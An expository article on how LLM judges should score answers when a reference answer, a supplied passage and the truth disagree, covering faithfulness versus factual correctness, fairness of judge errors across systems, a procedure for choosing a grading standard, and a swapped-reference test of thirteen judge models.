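# Fair scoring by LLM judges when an answer, the supplied evidence and the truth disagree

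## What an LLM judge does, and how evidence and truth can come apart

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares the answers of other AI systems. Developers turned to LLM judges because free prose is hard to score mechanically. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these metrics do poorly on open-ended tasks. A language model can tell that "he grew up in Corpus Christi" and "Corpus Christi, Texas" name the same hometown, and it can make such comparisons for thousands of answers. LLM judges now score public leaderboards, label training data and review customer-service agents' conversations.

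Most judges receive something to check an answer against, such as an answer key, a document or a log. This supplied evidence can be false or out of date, and it can contradict what the judge model learned in training. When the two conflict, the judge's verdict can depend on which one it relies on. That choice affects fairness as well as accuracy, because some of the systems under test will have answered from the evidence, and others from a memory much like the judge's own.

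### The judging task

In the simplest case a judge receives a question, a candidate answer, a piece of evidence and an instruction that states what counts as passing. For question answering, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write this as

v_i = LLM(q_i, r_i, c_i)

where q_i is the i-th question, r_i the reference answer (the answer that the benchmark declares correct), c_i the candidate answer and v_i the verdict. The instruction stays the same from item to item. One question in a Google benchmark asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, and the reference answer is Tommy Morgan. A candidate that mentions Morgan halfway through a paragraph should pass, and one that names another musician should fail.

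Li and colleagues describe judges that see one candidate, a pair or a longer list, and that return a score, a ranking or a selection. The format determines what the evaluator can estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes comparing two answers side by side, which yields a win rate, from grading each answer alone, which yields an estimate of accuracy. It also notes that many teams build a pipeline to measure one model's accuracy and then reuse it to compare several models.

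A judge can also return more than a pass or a fail. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its grading prompt tells the judge to mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Lee and colleagues call that prompt the de facto standard for question answering. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, the judge works through a checklist and returns an overall verdict, a rationale and a list of findings, each with a severity and a pointer to an event in the log. Any failed finding, however minor, fails the judge's part of the evaluation.

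A system's score is usually the share of its answers that the judge passed. Scoring methods vary, and the choice of method can change a ranking even if every verdict is right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of four factuality benchmarks. One of them, FACTS Parametric, is the source of the harmonica question and tests what models can recall without tools. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades every answer three times, and the benchmark averages the grades. OpenAI's o3 model got 57.0% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer far more often, 13.3% of the time against 1.9%, and so made fewer mistakes when it did answer. On SimpleQA's headline metric, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones, GPT-5 leads 59.7 to 57.6.

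### Three kinds of supplied evidence

A *reference answer* is usually a name, a date or a number, so the judge mainly has to decide whether the answer being scored means the same thing. Most of the work is in making sure the reference is correct. For FACTS Parametric, three human annotators checked each question and answer, and the team dropped any item for which no support was found in Wikipedia.

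A *source passage* is a longer text that the answer should stay within. FACTS Grounding, another benchmark in the suite, gives a system a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and an instruction to answer from that document alone. Two judge models grade each answer, and each passes it only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The score is the average of their pass rates. A further check fails answers that are accurate but too vague to be useful, since a system could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing.

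A *record or policy* states what happened, or what the rules were. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examines what a judge does with one such record, a dated list of which documents replaced which, when it reviews a finished answer. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a contact-centre conversation and the company's guidelines. For each of the agent's turns, the judge must name the guideline that applies and decide whether the agent broke it.

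The material an evaluator supplies limits what an LLM judge can assess. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) describes an airline agent that cancelled a reservation against policy. The benchmark's scoring compared the final state of the database with the correct state and failed the agent. An LLM judge read the conversation, which had ended politely, and passed the agent.

These kinds of evidence also differ in how much of their content the judge could have learned in training. Reference answers mostly concern public facts, so a large model is likely to have learned an answer already. But no model could have learned in training whether one particular passenger's booking was refundable.

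### Parametric knowledge and context-memory conflict

A model's parametric knowledge is what it stored in its weights during training, as opposed to what it reads in the prompt. A context-memory conflict occurs when the prompt contradicts that knowledge. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the standard taxonomy, which has two other types of conflict. In an intra-memory conflict, a model gives different answers to the same question when it is rephrased. In an inter-context conflict, two texts in the prompt contradict each other, as when a judge receives a reference answer and a retrieved page that contradicts it. Context-memory conflict is the main concern for judging, and a test question that produces one in the judge is a *conflict item*.

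Saying that a judge "believes" something is shorthand for how it answers when nobody supplies evidence. A single answer is a weak sign of belief, because models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) therefore count a proposition as a model's belief only if the model gives it under several phrasings of the question and rejects the contrary answer, though they consider this filter imperfect.

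### Faithfulness and factual correctness

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied evidence, even if that evidence is false. It is factually correct if it agrees with the world. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *FaithBench*, a benchmark of summaries with errors marked by human annotators, that the word "hallucination" blurs this distinction, because some researchers use it for untrue statements and others for statements that depart from the input. In their example, a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odourless is factually correct but unfaithful to the passage.

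Varying the passage and the answer gives all four combinations:

| Combination | Passage | Answer | Graded by the evidence | Graded by the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and true | Water is odourless | Water is odourless | Pass | Pass |
| Faithful and false | Water has a smell | Water has a smell | Pass | Fail |
| Unfaithful and true | Water has a smell | Water is odourless | Fail | Pass |
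| Unfaithful and false | Water is odourless | Water has a smell | Fail | Fail |

The choice of standard reverses the verdict only in the two middle rows. Sun and colleagues give a more harmful example of an answer that is faithful to the evidence but false. A passage on toothache recommended sanding down the decayed part of the tooth and applying motor oil. A system that had to answer from the passage repeated this advice, and the judge, GPT-4o, failed it as dangerous and incorrect. The answer deserved to fail as medical advice, but it should have passed if the test was whether the system could answer from a text.

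Answers can be unfaithful and true without any falsehood in the evidence, because a system may add a correct fact that the passage never mentions. Bao and colleagues label such additions "benign", and they are common enough to affect a ranking. Among the ten models in FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fifth-lowest rate of flawed summaries when the count left benign additions out. When the count included them, its rate rose from 62% to 84% and it fell to seventh. (The benchmark contains only difficult cases, on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so the rates are far higher than in ordinary use.)

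A model that does well by one standard may not do well by the other. In the FACTS results, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on recalling facts (76.4% to 63.2%) but lower on staying within a document (69.0% to 74.2%). The two tests use different questions, so we can't infer from these scores how any single answer would do by both standards.

Evaluators don't always keep the standards separate, either. In FACTS Multimodal, where systems answer questions about images, the judge fails any answer that contradicts a human-written list of facts, common knowledge or the image. Suppose the list contains an error that contradicts common knowledge. Read literally, the rule fails an answer that repeats the error, because it contradicts common knowledge, and also an answer that corrects the error, because it contradicts the list.

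### How conflicts arise in practice

The most ordinary reason for a model's memory to conflict with the evidence in its prompt is that the world has changed. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, lists updated information as a prevalent source of such conflicts. Law provides clear examples. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) builds questions from statutory provisions that legislators amended after the models' training data ended, and keeps only substantive amendments, such as a new deadline, threshold or amount. A judge with the same cutoff would remember the old deadline and read the new one in the evidence.

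Private documents cause a different kind of conflict. Yang and colleagues observe that contact centres in the same industry often differ in their workflows and compliance rules. The typical refund rule that a judge learned from public text may differ from a company's own policy, and no single refund rule is correct for every company.

Some benchmarks make the evidence conflict with the truth on purpose. Lee and colleagues cite two, IfQA and DisentQA, that put counterfactual statements in the context to test whether a system answers from that context or from memory. A system fails the test if it gives the true answer instead of the one the context supports.

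Reference answers can also be wrong by accident. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect reference answers when they cleaned up the SimpleQA questions for *SimpleQA Verified*. At one stage they compared the sources behind 1,218 remaining questions, corrected answers where they could, and discarded 145 questions (about 12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That figure is not an error rate for the references, since an ambiguous question can have a defensible answer, but a judge that knew the subject well would have had reason to object to some of the references.

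Finally, the evidence may come from a search. Many systems retrieve documents and answer from them, and a judge may receive the same documents to check the answer. Some of the retrieved pages can be outdated or deliberately misleading. According to *ConflictBank* (2024), earlier research on the causes of knowledge conflict has focused mainly on misinformation. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites an experiment in which outdated documents led a model to change answers it had previously got right.

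A judge's memory can be wrong too, so the existence of wrong references and misleading pages doesn't make it the safer guide. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models, without any documents, on 59 questions about errors that the responsible bodies had formally corrected, in fields such as EU law and internet standards. Most of the answers gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. Of the 127 that committed to one, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version. A judge has no direct access to the truth, so when it sets the evidence aside it grades by its own belief, which may be false on a conflict item.

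### What fairness requires

Whether a judge should grade by the evidence or by the truth depends on the purpose of the evaluation. With either standard, a judge is fair if answers that meet the stated standard equally well have the same chance of passing, whichever system wrote them and whether or not the judge believes them. When the standard is pass-or-fail, the judge's true acceptance rate is the share of answers meeting the standard that it passes, and its false acceptance rate is the share of answers failing the standard that it passes. For a fair judge, neither rate depends on which system wrote the answers or on whether the judge believes them.

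A judge can be fair in this sense without being useful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that marks every response correct. This judge treats all systems alike, but its scores don't measure accuracy because every system gets 100%.

Random error affects every system's answers at the same rates, so it makes the difference between systems look smaller without favoring any of them. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge has a true acceptance rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 5% for both systems, and the measured difference between them is 85% of the real one. Differential error occurs at rates that depend on the system graded or the kind of item. It does not cancel out when systems are compared, so it can create a difference, hide one or reverse it.

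Suppose two systems answer 100 questions about regulations, and the answers to 20 of them have changed since the judge was trained. An answer is correct if it agrees with the current text, which the judge has been given. System A answers all 100 from the current text. System B answers from a memory as old as the judge's, so it gets 80 right. If the judge follows the text on the 80 unchanged questions and its own memory on the other 20, A scores 80 and B scores 100. The judge has graded 80% of each system's answers correctly, so checking its accuracy, even separately for each system, would not reveal the problem. Epidemiologists have long known this problem from diagnostic tests that work differently in different groups of patients. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that the bias in a comparison comes from the difference in *signed* error between the groups.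 In this case, the judge's errors lower A's score by 20 points and raise B's by 20.

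## Choosing the standard: agreement with the evidence or truth

Before grading, an evaluator has to decide whether an answer passes by agreeing with the supplied evidence or by being true. Suppose a system reads a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The system replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, point out that researchers would disagree about this reply. A summarisation researcher might fail it for contradicting the source, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might pass it because it is true.

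Liu and colleagues argue that every evaluation makes three choices, often without stating them. The *reference world* is whatever counts as true for the task, which may be a single document, a database or the real world. The *view* is the part of that world that the system can see when it answers. The *conflict policy* determines which source wins when two disagree. Relative to these choices, each claim in an answer is true, false or unknown, and an answer hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false. For a summary, the document is the reference world and nothing outranks it. For an open question with no documents, the reference world is the real one, so a system that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is wrong, whatever it remembers from training. (Jon Fosse won.)

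Liu and colleagues concede that a policy for handling conflicting sources can be subjective. They ask evaluators to state their policy but do not recommend one, so the choice needs a separate justification.

### The case for scoring by the evidence

Lee and colleagues start from the premise that a benchmark can define what counts as correct. If the protocol counts an answer as correct when it agrees with the reference, a good judge relies on the reference rather than its own knowledge. Some grading prompts adopt this rule explicitly. The judge prompt in *TruthRL* (2025), a method for training models to be truthful, begins with an instruction to treat the ground truth as always correct.

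Readers can misunderstand a score even when its standard is defined. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a metric named Answer Accuracy, from the evaluation library RAGAS. Two judge prompts each compare an answer with the reference and award 0, 2 or 4 points. The metric then rescales the points to a range of 0 to 1 and averages them. Most readers will take "accuracy" to mean truth, but the score measures how closely the answer matches the reference, so it reflects truth only as far as the references are true.

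Lee and colleagues also observe that facts change over time and differ between regions, so a judge's memory may be out of date or wrong for the region in question. But references also go out of date, and when a 2026 model grades answers against a 2021 key, its memory may well be more accurate than the key. This argument favours the newer source, which an evaluator can identify only if the reference is dated. For open-domain questions, Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded, versioned source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. They accept that the judge then tests agreement with the snapshot rather than truth itself.

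The case is stronger for private documents, because a judge can't work out from general knowledge when a particular contract ends. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), which compares ways of giving legal documents to a model, has 20 questions with verified reference answers. Its judge must treat those answers as authoritative and look first for exact figures, dates, party names and clause citations. But private documents also contain claims about the public world. A staff handbook, for example, may misstate the notice period that the law requires. An answer that repeats the handbook is right if the employee asked for the handbook's notice period, but wrong if they asked for the legal one.

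The remaining argument is that verdicts based on evidence are reproducible. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, two authors independently graded model answers using the official answer and the relevant legal texts. The task did not require specialist legal knowledge, and their verdicts agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.) But two people who share a wrong answer key would agree just as well, so reproducibility doesn't prove that the verdicts are right. The evidence also left some room for discretion. The benchmark's LLM judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, and in nearly all the other cases it failed an answer that people had passed. Some of those answers were consistent with the official one but less specific, and a grader can't tell from the official answer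 alone how much detail is enough.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define the evidence standard precisely. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a typical listener would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately leave out whether the statement is true. Applying the test still takes some knowledge. In one of their examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The claim that he was 25 when it was released passes, although the passage never mentions his age. In another, the evidence lists the running times of three films, and a judge can add them up to check the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if it knows that these are the films in it. So a judge that scores by the evidence has to use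 what it knows to interpret the evidence, but not to correct it.

### The case for scoring by the truth

People usually consult a system to learn about the world, and an answer that matches a faulty answer key doesn't help them do that. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) takes this view furthest by counting as a hallucination any statement that leads a reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally correct. In its example, a basketball report said that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas added 15. This implies that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, but he scored his 15 points for the other team.

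The most common reason to let a judge depart from the supplied evidence is that references can be wrong. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) lists a "World Knowledge Override", to be used sparingly, among the conditions under which an answer may pass. On a test of 500 facts, its judge was right about 92% of the time for short answers and 94% for long ones. Those figures combine all the grading conditions, so they don't show whether the overrides were correct.

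Allowing a judge to override the reference also lets the judge's factual errors affect the scores, and gives credit mainly to systems that make the same errors. If a judge flags a reference as wrong, the evaluator can check it, correct any error and regrade every system against the corrected version. This takes more work than an override, but it treats the systems alike and leaves a record. If a reference is incomplete rather than wrong, evaluators can retrieve further facts for the judge.

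Sources can also be false, like the passage that prescribed motor oil for toothache. Rashkin and colleagues' answer is to measure source quality separately, so that attribution shows only whether the answer matches its source. This works well for a developer who controls both the system and its sources, but it doesn't help a user who receives the bad advice.

Preventing harm is the best reason to care about truth, but a verdict on truth is a poor measure of harm. Reiter describes software that summarises a doctor's conversation with a patient. Reporting wrongly that the patient had been vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while reporting wrongly that the patient's wife had been vomiting probably would not. Both statements are false, so a true-or-false verdict penalises them equally. An evaluator concerned about harm needs to grade it separately.

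All three arguments share a practical difficulty, because scoring answers against the truth requires some source for what is true. Two rubrics in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) show the problem. Without a reference, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how truthful an answer is, relying only on its own knowledge. With a reference that the prompt describes as "known to be correct", the judge rates how consistent the answer is with that reference. An evaluator who wants truth usually does better to find more reliable evidence and have the judge follow it.

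Some questions have no such evidence. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) asks who could say what is objectively true in a political essay. van Deemter separates the question of whether an output follows from its input from the question of whether it is true, and argues that which one applies depends on the task.

### How the task changes the right answer

Sun and colleagues tested that idea by keeping a conflict fixed and changing the task. They first established which of several documented answers a model believed, then gave it a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a model that believed flying boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction was that the planet's gravity caused them, and the absurd one was that an alien dance party did.

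They used these passages in five types of task. One question is about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. Suppose the model would answer "fishing" without the passage, but according to the passage, many residents work in IT, medicine, engineering and trading.

| Task type | What the model should use | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-free | The passage, copied word for word | The passage's sentence about IT and the other fields |
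| Contextual | The passage alone | IT, medicine, engineering, trading |
| Parametric | Its own knowledge alone | Fishing |
| Parametric-contextual | Its own knowledge and the passage | Both, with the conflict explained |
| Retrieval-augmented | Two passages, one for each answer | Both, with the conflict explained |

The answer "Fishing" is wrong in the contextual task and right in the parametric one, although the question and the passage are the same. A judge that always preferred the passage, or always preferred its own knowledge, would misgrade the answer in one of the tasks.

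Sun and colleagues tested six models as answerers and report that conflict hurt all of them on every type of task except copying. When told to use only the passage, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeable ones, so it was still relying on its memory. When told to ignore the passage, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeable passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, so it was still relying on the passage. Its accuracy with an absurd contradiction was 71.8%.

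Grading against a reference resembles the contextual task, since the judge should compare two texts without relying on its own view of the facts. Sun and colleagues noticed that an LLM judge was vulnerable to conflict in this role, so they switched most of their tasks to multiple choice to avoid using one. In their small study of the problem, GPT-4o and two human annotators graded 50 free-text answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The average kappa between GPT-4o and the humans was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the two humans.

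If two graders would agree by chance on a third to a half of the items, that gap amounts to only three or four answers out of 50. Kappa also counts every kind of disagreement, including disputes about wording or partial credit. The evidence that memory caused some of the disagreements comes from Sun and colleagues' own reading of them, and their published example is the toothache item.

### Was the toothache verdict an error?

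The question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". The system's answer first said that most sudden tooth pain can be dealt with at home, then repeated the passage's remedies, including sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o failed the answer because these remedies were dangerous and, according to GPT-4o, contradicted the correct answer.

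This verdict was correct judged by the truth but an error judged by the reference. The answer amounts to "yes", and sanding your own tooth at home, however unwise, is consistent with treating a toothache at home. The grading prompt told the judge not to fact-check and to accept invented details as long as the main answer was right.

The verdict was partly excusable given the prompt, which also required that extra information not "reshape one's perception" of the main answer. Advice to apply motor oil arguably does that to a plain "yes". The prompt's worked examples also contain only a question, the acceptable answers and a response, with no source passage. If the judge received the toothache item in that format, it could not have known that the remedies came from the text. The verdict was probably still a mistake under the instructions as a whole, because the judge's stated reasons were harm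 and a contradiction that did not exist. But the item is weak evidence that a judge will overrule a passage it can see, and it better supports the conclusion that a prompt can impose two standards at once.

Sun and colleagues warn that stronger models may be worse judges in this respect. This is an inference, because they tested GPT-5.2 only as an answerer. They cite its more stable beliefs compared with the other models, and the fact that its accuracy fell most steeply when it was supposed to answer from memory and the passage disagreed. In the second case, however, GPT-5.2 followed the passage, which is the opposite of what GPT-4o did on the toothache item. The 31-point drop on the contextual task supports the warning better. As evidence against the warning, Lee and colleagues found that the stronger GPT-5, used as a judge, lost far less accuracy than GPT-4o when the reference was false.

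### True statements that the source does not contain

The answers discussed so far contradict the evidence or repeat its errors. Far more often, an answer adds something that the evidence neither supports nor rules out. Van Deemter gives the example of a database entry for a cheap Italian restaurant. Describing it as an affordable Norwegian restaurant contradicts the entry, while describing it as an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant adds a claim that may be true.

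Before LLM judges existed, summarisation researchers argued about whether a summary may include true facts from outside the document. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found no consensus, but favoured allowing such facts if they improve the summary. One of their BBC articles, about the contest for mayor of London, never gave the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one model's summary both gave it as 2016. Human summaries in that dataset often contain true information missing from the article, so a judge that penalised every addition would fail many of the summaries that the models were trained to imitate.

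But their data supported the stricter standard. Three annotators read each summary of 500 articles, written by four systems and by the original journalists. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained something the article did not support, and over 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong. The model that correctly supplied "2016" also invented a Conservative politician called Zac Goldwin. With errors this common, a ban on additions would have deprived readers of very little correct information.

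A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) reported different results in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by a newer model, BART. About 15.5% of the items were absent from the source but true, and 14.8% were absent and labelled not factual. So just over half of the additions were true, and the real share may be higher, because the annotators counted anything they could not confirm online as not factual. One true addition identified the article's "Mr Juncker" as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which would help most readers.

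The two studies counted different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But Maynez and colleagues had also found that pretrained models, which were trained on more background text, made the highest share of true additions. If that trend continued, a statement's absence from the source is now a weaker sign that it is false. The case for a strict rule then depends more on what readers need. Someone reading a summary of a witness statement wants to know what the witness said, so even a true addition would mislead them.

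FaithBench, Bao and colleagues' benchmark, uses labels that let the evaluator choose the standard. *Unwanted* marks departures from the source that a reader would object to. *Benign* marks content that the source does not support but that a reader would accept because common knowledge or simple reasoning supports it. *Questionable* marks cases on which reasonable people disagree. Evaluators can use these labels to report both a strict count and a lenient one.

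To label an addition benign, the judge has to know whether it is true, so it relies on its own knowledge in an evaluation that was supposed to depend on the source. A judge with outdated knowledge will excuse outdated additions. Some additions cannot be checked at all. In a study of advertisements, van Deemter encouraged annotators to overlook claims such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", reasoning that nobody could easily prove them false in court.

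### Lenient rules and separate verdicts

Instructions for grading against a reference answer differ in how they treat added information. Suppose the reference is "December 20" and the answer is "December 20, in Paris". The guidelines for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) pass this answer as long as the extra information is not incorrect, and they let a grader who lacks the knowledge to decide mark it as "maybe correct". Sun and colleagues' prompt would pass it even if the event took place in Lyon, because the date is right and the city does not change it. *Inject or Navigate?* penalizes facts that the reference does not support, so "in Paris" could count against the answer even if it is true. An instruction to grade by the reference therefore also needs a rule for additions.

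A judge needs little knowledge of the world to apply a rule that penalises only contradictions. But under this rule, a system can add invented claims to a correct answer without losing marks. That may be acceptable in a quiz with one-line answers, but not in a report that someone will read in full.

Evaluators can also ask for separate verdicts on faithfulness and factual correctness. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had human raters and LLM judges score 5,364 responses along six dimensions. Faithfulness, scored on a five-point scale, covers whether the output reflects the input without adding unrelated information. Factual accuracy is part of a separate dimension, logical correctness, scored on a three-point scale. On such a form, the reply about Sherlock Holmes could score low on faithfulness and high on correctness, and readers of the results would see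 why.

Separate verdicts take more work, and the verdict on correctness needs its own evidence, or it will reflect the judge's beliefs. They also postpone the choice of standard if somebody later wants a single ranking, because combining the verdicts means giving each standard a weight. Cheng and colleagues explain that the FACTS suite tests recall, search, images and supplied documents separately, then combines the results into one score.

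### A decision procedure

In most cases, an evaluator can choose the standard by answering four questions. The evaluator should answer them before writing the judge's instructions, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the standard that makes a favoured system look good.

1. What did the developer promise the user? A promise to report what a document says calls for faithfulness. A promise to answer questions about the world calls for factual correctness.
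2. Who vouches for the evidence? A signed contract settles what the parties agreed, and a checked answer key has its compilers behind it. Nobody answers for a page that a search engine happened to return.
3. Did the prompt tell the system to rely on the evidence? If it did not, a system that answered correctly from memory has broken no rule, and failing it would be unfair.
4. What does a false answer cost? If the cost is high, faithfulness alone is not enough, even when the promise and the prompt both point to it.

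Closed-document question answering is the easiest case, and the judge should score by the evidence. A lawyer who asks when a lease ends wants the date in the lease, the parties confirmed the text by signing it, and the prompt tells the system to use only that text. The prompt in *Inject or Navigate?* adds a useful rule: if the reference states that the documents do not contain the answer, a system that replies "not found" is correct, and one that invents a plausible answer is wrong. By the same logic, a true fact recalled from a news report should not pass, because the lawyer would wrongly believe that the documents contain it. The consequences of a wrong score still matter here, but they are a reason to check the reference answers carefully, since any error in them would carry over into the scores.

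With open search, the user expects an answer that is true now. The prompt tells the system to search, but doesn't tell it to accept every result. The judge should therefore score by the truth, and the best available substitute for the truth is a reference answer that people have checked and dated. In their example of answering from retrieved documents, Liu and colleagues rank the documents above the model's memory, but they also assume that the documents are correct. That assumption suits a curated library better than the open web. If good sources disagree and the evaluator can't establish which is right, the judge can follow the rule from Sun and colleagues' retrieval task and pass answers that report both positions and explain the conflict. The judge can still use the retrieved pages for a second verdict on whether the system represented its sources accurately.

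Medical advice should be scored for both factual correctness and faithfulness to the evidence. For example, a hospital may instruct an assistant to answer patients' questions from leaflets that the hospital vouches for. That would normally justify scoring by the evidence alone, but patients expect advice that is safe to follow, and a false answer could injure them. The main verdict should therefore be factual correctness, and the judge should receive current clinical guidelines so that it does not have to grade from memory. The second verdict should be faithfulness to the leaflet. An answer that repeats an outdated dose from the leaflet would then pass on faithfulness and fail on correctness, so the hospital would know to correct the leaflet before blaming the model.

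A medical subject does not always call for this treatment. The documents in FACTS Grounding cover medicine among other fields, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Benchmark answers aren't used to treat patients, so faithfulness is a reasonable standard there, though a high score is no evidence that a model gives good medical advice. Summaries of consultations also call for faithfulness, despite their high stakes. If a patient tells the doctor that antibiotics cured her flu, the summary should record that she said so, and a judge should pass it even though antibiotics don't work on viruses.

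## Testing whether a judge follows a reference answer it disbelieves

An evaluator who wants answers scored against a reference has to check that the judge uses it. When the reference is correct, a judge that follows it gives the same verdicts as a judge that ignores it and grades correctly without it. Only a wrong reference can separate them, so the test has to include some deliberately. Lee and colleagues replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether the judges' verdicts changed to match.

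### How the swapped-reference test works

Lee and colleagues took their questions from four existing datasets. They used 1,000 each from NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google), PopQA (questions about people and things, many of them obscure) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, whose questions are about facts that change at different speeds. For each question they prepared a true reference, a false one (the swapped reference), and a candidate answer to match each. GPT-4o wrote the candidates as full sentences because judges usually grade sentences. Human annotators checked the swaps and the answers.

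One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup. The true reference is Gianluigi Buffon, and the test can replace him in several ways:

| Swap | Source of the false reference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Another answer of the same type (person, date, place and so on) from the same dataset | Joyce John II |
| Plausible | A mistake that a person might make, written by GPT-5 | Jens Lehmann |
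| High popularity | One of the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia views | Elizabeth II |
| Low popularity | One of the 50 people in PopQA with the fewest views | Izumi Iimura |
| Judge's belief | The judge's own answer, where it differs from the true reference | Depends on the judge |

The first four kinds of swap are meant to contradict the judge's knowledge. A plausible swap, for example, stayed in the test only if all thirteen judges rejected it as an answer to the question. The judge's-belief swap instead supplies a reference that matches the judge's belief.

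Each question then yields four grading tasks. Since the standard is agreement with the reference, the right verdicts are these:

| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Pass |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Fail |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Pass |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Fail |

All four comparisons are easy for anyone who only has to match names. The last two require the judge to pass a false answer and fail a true one.

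The thirteen judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, three of Meta's Llama models, and seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. They graded with the standard SimpleQA prompt, under which an answer passes if it contains the important information in the "gold target" and contradicts none of it. The prompt doesn't mention that the target might be wrong.

### The accuracy gap

Lee and colleagues calculate a judge's accuracy separately for true and for swapped references:

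accuracy = ½ × (share of matching answers passed + share of contradicting answers failed)

Accuracy here is the average of the true acceptance rate and the correct rejection rate (100% minus the false acceptance rate). The gap is accuracy with true references minus accuracy with swapped ones.

For example, when GPT-4o judged NQ-Open answers against the true reference, it passed 94.5% of the answers that matched it and failed 98.5% of those that contradicted it, for an accuracy of 96.5%. With a randomly swapped reference, it still failed 91.7% of the answers that contradicted the reference but passed only 26.8% of those that matched it. Its accuracy fell to 59.3%, a gap of about 37 points.

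GPT-5's accuracy on the same kind of items fell by less than 3 points, from 98.4% with true references to 95.7% with swapped ones. With swapped references, it failed 92.6% of the answers that contradicted the reference and passed 98.7% of those that matched it. The corresponding rates with true references were 99.7% and 97.1%.

A judge that ignored the reference and graded perfectly from memory would get every true-reference item right and every swapped one wrong, for a gap of 100 points. A judge that always followed the reference would have a gap of zero, but so would one that flipped a coin. The gap therefore means little without the accuracies themselves.

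On NQ-Open with plausible swaps, Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest Llama model in the test, had a gap of only 4 points, compared with 13 for GPT-4o. Its gap was small partly because it graded badly with either reference. Even when given the true reference, it passed 36% of the false answers.

### Two opposite errors

A judge can depart from a false reference by failing an answer that matches it or by passing a true answer that contradicts it. The gap combines these errors, and judges with similar gaps can have opposite faults. The results on SciQ with random swaps show this best:

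| Judge | Fails answers that match the false reference | Passes true answers that contradict it | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 81.7% | 8.8% | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 7.3% | 76.0% | 40.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52.9% | 76.9% | 57.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 5.6% | 25.4% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% | 2.3 |

GPT-4o failed most answers that repeated a false reference, but it rarely passed a true answer that contradicted one. It behaved as if an answer had to match both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small Alibaba model trained to reason before it answers, passed almost every answer that matched the reference and three-quarters of the true answers that didn't, as if matching either the reference or its own knowledge were enough. Qwen-3-4B, the version without this training, had nearly the same gap but erred in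 the same way as GPT-4o.

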